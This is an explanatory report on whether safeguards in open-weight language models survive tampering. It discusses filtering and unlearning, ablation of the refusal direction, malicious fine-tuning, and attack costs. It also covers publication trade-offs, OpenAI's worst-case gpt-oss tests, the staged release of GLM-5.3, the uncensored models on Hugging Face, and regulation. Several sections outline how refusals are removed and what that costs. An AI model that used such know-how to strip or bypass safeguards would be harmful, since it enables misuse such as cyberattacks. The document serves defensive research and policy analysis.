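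Filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on how well the filter works. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, while undoing the removal of individual words and phrases took 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it improved steeply as soon as fine-tuning began. A high error rate before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how long a safeguard will last.

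### Copying an unlearned model

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. If the teacher has knowledge that no longer affects its outputs, a student that starts from random weights should not learn it.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests this idea on small models trained on Korean and English text or on arithmetic, using RMU and two other unlearning methods. The distilled models took about as long to relearn the missing skill as models that had never seen the relevant data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of fine-tuning.

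The main drawback is cost. Each student trained for as many steps as the original model, so a developer would pay for roughly a second training run. That might still be worthwhile if the developer cannot reliably sort the original data.

Roland and colleagues avoid the second run by adding a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. During training, text on a subject mainly changes that subject's module, which the developer can delete before releasing the weights. In an 800-million-parameter model, this method resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering. It worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the labels gone, its models learned the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model does in 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtered models.

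### Which training choices survive ablation

Changes to the training data can also affect refusal. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares 1.7-billion-parameter models, based on the SmolLM2 design, that differ in how their developers treated unsafe text. Some were trained only on text that a classifier rated safe. Others were also trained on unsafe passages rewritten as educational material, tags marking harmful content, examples of refusals, or all of these. Even the model trained on unfiltered text had later safety training, so the comparison measures what the data changes add to that training.

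In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) ablated a direction meant to control refusal in six of these models and four widely used ones. They gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to each of the ten original models and their ten ablated versions. ChatGPT-5 judged whether each answer was a refusal, and its judgments closely matched human labels on a sample of ten prompts.

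Filtering alone did little to preserve refusals. The model that had also seen rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other before ablation, but afterwards it answered many of them. Adding either tags or examples of refusals reduced this loss, and the model trained with all of these methods lost the fewest refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues think the combination spreads safety across more of the model's features, so that removing one direction weakens it less.

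The attack may have been too weak to establish this. It did not reduce refusals in Qwen3, although Muhamed and colleagues' ablation worked even on a Qwen3 model with circuit breakers. Agnihotri and colleagues also describe subtracting each prompt set's average before looking for the direction. That step removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. The models that appeared robust might therefore fail against a better direction or a search over several settings. With 50 harmful prompts, each refusal rate also has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

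The study counted refusals, so it did not measure whether filtering removed knowledge. A model that agreed to help counted as a failure even if it had nothing useful to offer. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models from the same series and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data.

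### What the attacker has to pay for

For a model that really lacks the knowledge, an attacker's main costs are data, expertise and training the model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run like those of O'Brien and colleagues would take about ten hours on an H200, a powerful data-centre chip, and cost $50. A search with 40 such runs would cost $2,000, and a guided search that needed half as many would save $1,000.

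The data could cost far more than the training runs. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP data sets and tests, and they think an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training data. If the data cost $20,000, halving the number of runs would save less than 5% of the total.

That comparison may make filtering look more effective than it is, because the $200,000 also paid for exam questions an attacker would not need. Someone who needs only published papers might get them for almost nothing. Most of the relevant protein data are already public, which is why Maiwald and colleagues could put the total cost of recovery at less than $80. Filtering probably gives the most protection when the missing information is hard to find, but nobody has measured how the quality of an attacker's data affects the result.

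Expertise also matters, because the attacker has to choose the right documents and recognize whether the model's answers are correct. An automated judge cannot reliably check those answers if it lacks knowledge of the subject. The fine-tuning itself is routine, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands.

Training a model that uses ten times as many parameters for each token on the same amount of text takes about ten times the computation, so the $50 run would cost roughly $500. The savings from efficient search grow at the same rate, but they apply only to choosing the training settings. The attacker still has to find the data and pay for at least one successful run.

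## Publishing search methods, releasing weights and hosting altered models

Researchers who find a more efficient way to search for interventions have to decide whether to publish it. The argument that publication mainly helps attackers has four premises:

1. Better search methods reduce the number of trials an attacker needs.
2. The number of trials is a real obstacle to attackers.
3. Attackers have no cheaper way to get a model without working safeguards.
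4. Attackers gain more from publication than defenders do.

If any of the first three is false, publication does little to help attackers. If only the fourth is false, it helps attackers but helps defenders at least as much.

### Do better methods save trials?

Published search methods probably save attackers some trials, but not many. In the steering experiments on 20 concepts, a better choice of layers saved five or six trials per search, but none of the concepts was refusal. Public tools for removing safeguards already include a Bayesian optimizer, so a new method helps attackers only if it works better than that one.

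The general search methods are already public. Fisher wrote about designed experiments in 1926, and the tree-structured Parzen estimator dates from 2011. Researchers could withhold only work that applies these methods to safeguards, such as findings on which measurements predict a good refusal direction or which settings break a particular defence.

### Are trials an obstacle?

A 200-trial search on a small model without special defences, such as one with 8 billion parameters, costs a few dollars, so halving the number of trials saves only a dollar or so.

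Very large models cost more to search. The weights of a model with 3 trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, would take up 1.5 terabytes, so running it might take 24 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the hypothetical $3 per chip-hour used earlier, that would cost $72 an hour. If each trial takes ten minutes, 200 trials would take 33 hours and cost $2,400, and halving the number of trials would save $1,200. That saving would matter to a hobbyist, but not to someone who can spend a million dollars on computing.

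Defences can increase the number of trials an attacker needs beyond what they can run, whatever the model's size. If only one setting in a thousand works, a much better search method could determine whether an attacker with a fixed budget succeeds, although Bayesian optimization helps least in this situation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the main concern. Software that chooses the settings automatically reduces the skill needed, even if it runs as many trials as before. Such a tool could therefore help attackers more than a paper showing how to cut the average search from 14 trials to eight.

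### Do attackers have a cheaper route?

Fine-tuning removes ordinary safety training within dozens of steps, but Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to first try ablation or supplying the start of a compliant answer, because neither requires training.

Attackers can get past some models' safeguards without altering the models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, which led the cybersecurity comparison described earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), they report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI found similarly weak refusals in DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

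An attacker can also download a copy that someone else has altered. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026. By early October, someone had uploaded a version without safeguards to a public platform and advertised it for cyberattacks, and it had already been taken down. Within five or six weeks of the release, other people had therefore been able to download an altered copy without running the search themselves.

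Downloading an altered model carries a risk of malware, so a cautious attacker might prefer to alter one personally. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), a security researcher scanned every public model on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, in November 2026 and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The uploader behind the largest campaign had advertised two of the five as "uncensored".

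The third premise is most plausible just after the release of a large model that resists both fine-tuning and ablation, before anyone has shared an altered copy. None of the defences described so far has been shown to make a large model resist both.

### Who gains more from publication?

Developers can use the same search methods as attackers to test and tune their defences, but they have to choose a defence before releasing the weights. An attack published after release works on every copy already downloaded, and helps defenders only with future models.

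In ordinary software security, a researcher can report a flaw privately and give the company time to send out a fix before publishing. When the flaw is in an open-weight model, the developer can fix only the next release, because it can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

This is the strongest argument for restricting publication, and OpenAI's researchers took it seriously when they studied how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe their methods only in outline, and they did not release the altered models. They judged that, at this level of detail, the benefits of transparency outweighed the help to attackers.

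The best case for openness is that secrecy makes defences look stronger than they are. Qi and colleagues discovered the weaknesses in TAR and RepNoise using code and models that the inventors had released. Latent adversarial training also looked effective until a 200-trial search defeated it. A developer who never saw that result might release a more dangerous model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, also counts testers' ability to use the same public tools as attackers among the benefits of open weights.

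Publication also does little extra damage while existing safeguards are weak. Tampering made all 21 models in TamperBench highly harmful, so a better search method could hardly have made the outcome worse. If someone built a lasting defence, an efficient attack on it would be far more useful to attackers, so the case for restricting publication becomes stronger as defences improve.

Researchers can also choose how much to release:

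| What researchers release | Value to defenders | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates at several search budgets | They learn which defences fail, and how soon | Little, beyond knowing which models to target |
| An outline of the method | They can build a similar test | Some, for people with the skill to rebuild it |
| Working code and settings | They can repeat the test exactly and find mistakes in it | Much of the skill is no longer needed |
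| The altered model | They can study it without altering one themselves | No search is needed |

For current models, publishing results and general methods seems worth the small amount of help it gives attackers. Deciding whether to publish working code is harder, because independent checks like Qi and colleagues' depend on it. Researchers could share the code privately with other testers, but then fewer people would check it. Supporting a paper is rarely a good enough reason to publish an altered version of a highly capable model.

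### Testing the most dangerous version first

A developer who expects the safeguards to fail can measure what the model would do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. For that test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expert knowledge, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

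They first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers. Here it rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on a set of difficult science questions. The training settings needed only mild tuning, so even a thorough attack took little search, at least for experts.

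The researchers then tried to make the model more capable. They trained it to research biology questions with a web browser and, for cybersecurity, to solve 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

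The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with web browsing. The cybersecurity training made little difference. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on the cybersecurity tests, and no model broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. The released model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its scores.

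OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level. It also reports that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Both findings supported the decision to release gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools basic, so a real attacker might get further. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also estimate that the model could solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles with 367 attempts at each. Someone looking for flaws in downloaded code could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection.

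Comparing a new model only with existing ones can also hide risk that builds up over many releases. If each of ten releases scores 3 points higher than the last, no single release adds much risk, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well as the increase. They also predicted that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level. Their reassuring results apply to a model from August 2025, and open-weight models have become far more capable since.

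Other developers have begun to describe similar assessments. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company approached the release of its Inkling models. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the people who would have to deal with misuse are ready, then chooses the most open form of release that the evidence supports. There is still no standard way to do these assessments, and a search that finds nothing dangerous may have been too short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes rigorous estimation of the worst case as an unsolved problem.

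If the altered model is harmless enough, the difficulty of removing its safeguards hardly matters, and neither does efficient search. Concordia AI and Z.ai apply this reasoning in their framework, recommending a full release only when the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. They recommend staged or restricted access when the risk is tolerable only with extra protection, and suspending the release when a model crosses a "red line" for unacceptable harm. Efficient search matters mainly in the middle case, where a safeguard that lasted a few more months might change the decision.

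### Staged release and what it costs

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai offered access through its own service, and finally it published the weights. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model's ability to find security flaws had grown faster than planned. The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4 for the previous version.

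The delay lasted two weeks, and Z.ai said it used the time for extra safety evaluation. ChinaTechNews (2026), in an article on the company's claims about the model's cyber-defence skills, quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying a model's weights. Concordia AI later presented the release as a good example in the framework it wrote with Z.ai, so it is not an independent judge.

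The delay did not produce lasting safeguards. Z.ai had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but downloaded copies have only the trained refusals, which Anthropic's researchers easily bypassed a month later. The main benefit of a delay like this is that defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it.

Two weeks is a short time for that. About five months before Fasano and colleagues published their tests of GLM-5.3, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with comparable hacking skills. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Each flaw must still be fixed after it is found, so even a head start of several months leaves a lot of work unfinished.

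A developer can also offer the weights only to approved users, or keep them private and host the model as a service. Restricted downloads allow more outside research than a hosted service does, but if one approved user leaks the file, the weights become public. A hosted service keeps the developer in control, but it lacks most of the benefits of open weights.

Those reasons are substantial. Besides research and private use, Concordia AI and Z.ai list independent checks of developers' claims, offline use, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. They also argue that open weights reduce dependence on a few rich companies and countries. Security teams can run open-weight models on their own systems and adapt them for defence. Most of the research on tamper resistance described so far required open weights.

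Some of these benefits would remain if developers withheld only their most capable models, because much research and many ordinary applications work well with smaller ones. Security teams would lose more, since they may need a model as capable as the one an attacker uses.

### How many altered models are online

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in the online publication *Transformer* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is roughly 0.2% of the 3.27 million or so public models on the site in late November.

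The count only roughly measures the number of altered models. It leaves out models that uploaders did not tag, and may count several versions of the same model separately. A tag does not prove that the alteration worked or left the model useful. The count also does not show how many people downloaded the models or why. Still, 6,500 models are more than enough for an attacker, who needs only one good copy of a capable model.

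Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model altered only to stop refusing requests was not necessarily designed for any of these purposes. The company removed the version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. It left up another altered version from the same uploader, which refused 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Other models advertised for offensive hacking also stayed up. The company did not answer *Transformer*'s questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

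A rule based on what a model was designed for is hard to apply, because the hosting platform often has only the uploader's description. Two models may behave almost identically and differ mainly in how their uploaders advertise them. If the platform removes only the one advertised for crime, its uploader can rename it. A rule based on behaviour would be harder to evade, but the platform would have to test very large models and would also remove copies that researchers use.

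Opinions differ on whether Hugging Face should remove these models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, told *Transformer* that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering altered models to everyone is a different matter. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the article, reports that he also accepts that security professionals can use altered models to investigate vulnerabilities. The developer of one safeguard-removal tool said that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research identified the refusal direction, said he felt torn and called for a middle course that lets people customize models without removing nearly every restriction.

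Removing a file has limited effect once people have copied it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitated real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Takedowns can still make altered models harder to find, which probably matters most for people who could not alter a model themselves.

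Many people also lack the hardware to run the largest models. Even the smallest version of GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. People who buy access to an altered model hosted by someone else need neither this hardware nor the skill to change the weights. However, such a service is easier to interrupt than the use of a downloaded file, because it depends on rented chips, payment systems and a public address.

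### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Developers can follow an accompanying code of practice to show that they comply. For the most capable models, including openly licensed ones, the duties include evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

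A person who alters a model can take on a provider's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It is unclear how this applies to ablation, which adds no knowledge or skills but stops the model from refusing to use those it has. A regulator could argue that removing refusals increases the systemic risk of a highly capable model. Enforcing the duties against an anonymous uploader would still be difficult. Concordia AI and Z.ai say responsibility for harmful modifications is unsettled.

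EU law also bans some harmful uses directly. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A rule like this applies to the harmful product however its maker obtained the model, but it does not prohibit removing a model's safeguards for other purposes.

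The US approach relies mainly on voluntary testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and to develop classified tests of their hacking skills. Neither measure requires a developer to show that its safeguards resist tampering. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights became public, so it could warn defenders but not affect the release.

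Developers can set conditions in a model's licence. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review before a company with annual revenue above $10 billion offers the model as a service to others, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Smaller hosts are exempt, and an attacker would ignore the licence. Concordia AI and Z.ai note that such restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions.

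Counter-terrorism specialists have proposed that developers try to remove their own models' safeguards before an open release and publish the results. If the safeguards fail on a highly capable model, they want the developer to restrict or withhold the weights. They also want companies that rent out computing power to check on customers who run altered models at scale.

Publishing such results would be a clear improvement, since OpenAI was the only developer in Casper and colleagues' review to report tests against tampering. But a model can pass a test with one fixed attack and fail a longer search, so a useful rule would set a minimum search budget for each type of attack. Regulators would need to raise that minimum as search methods improved.
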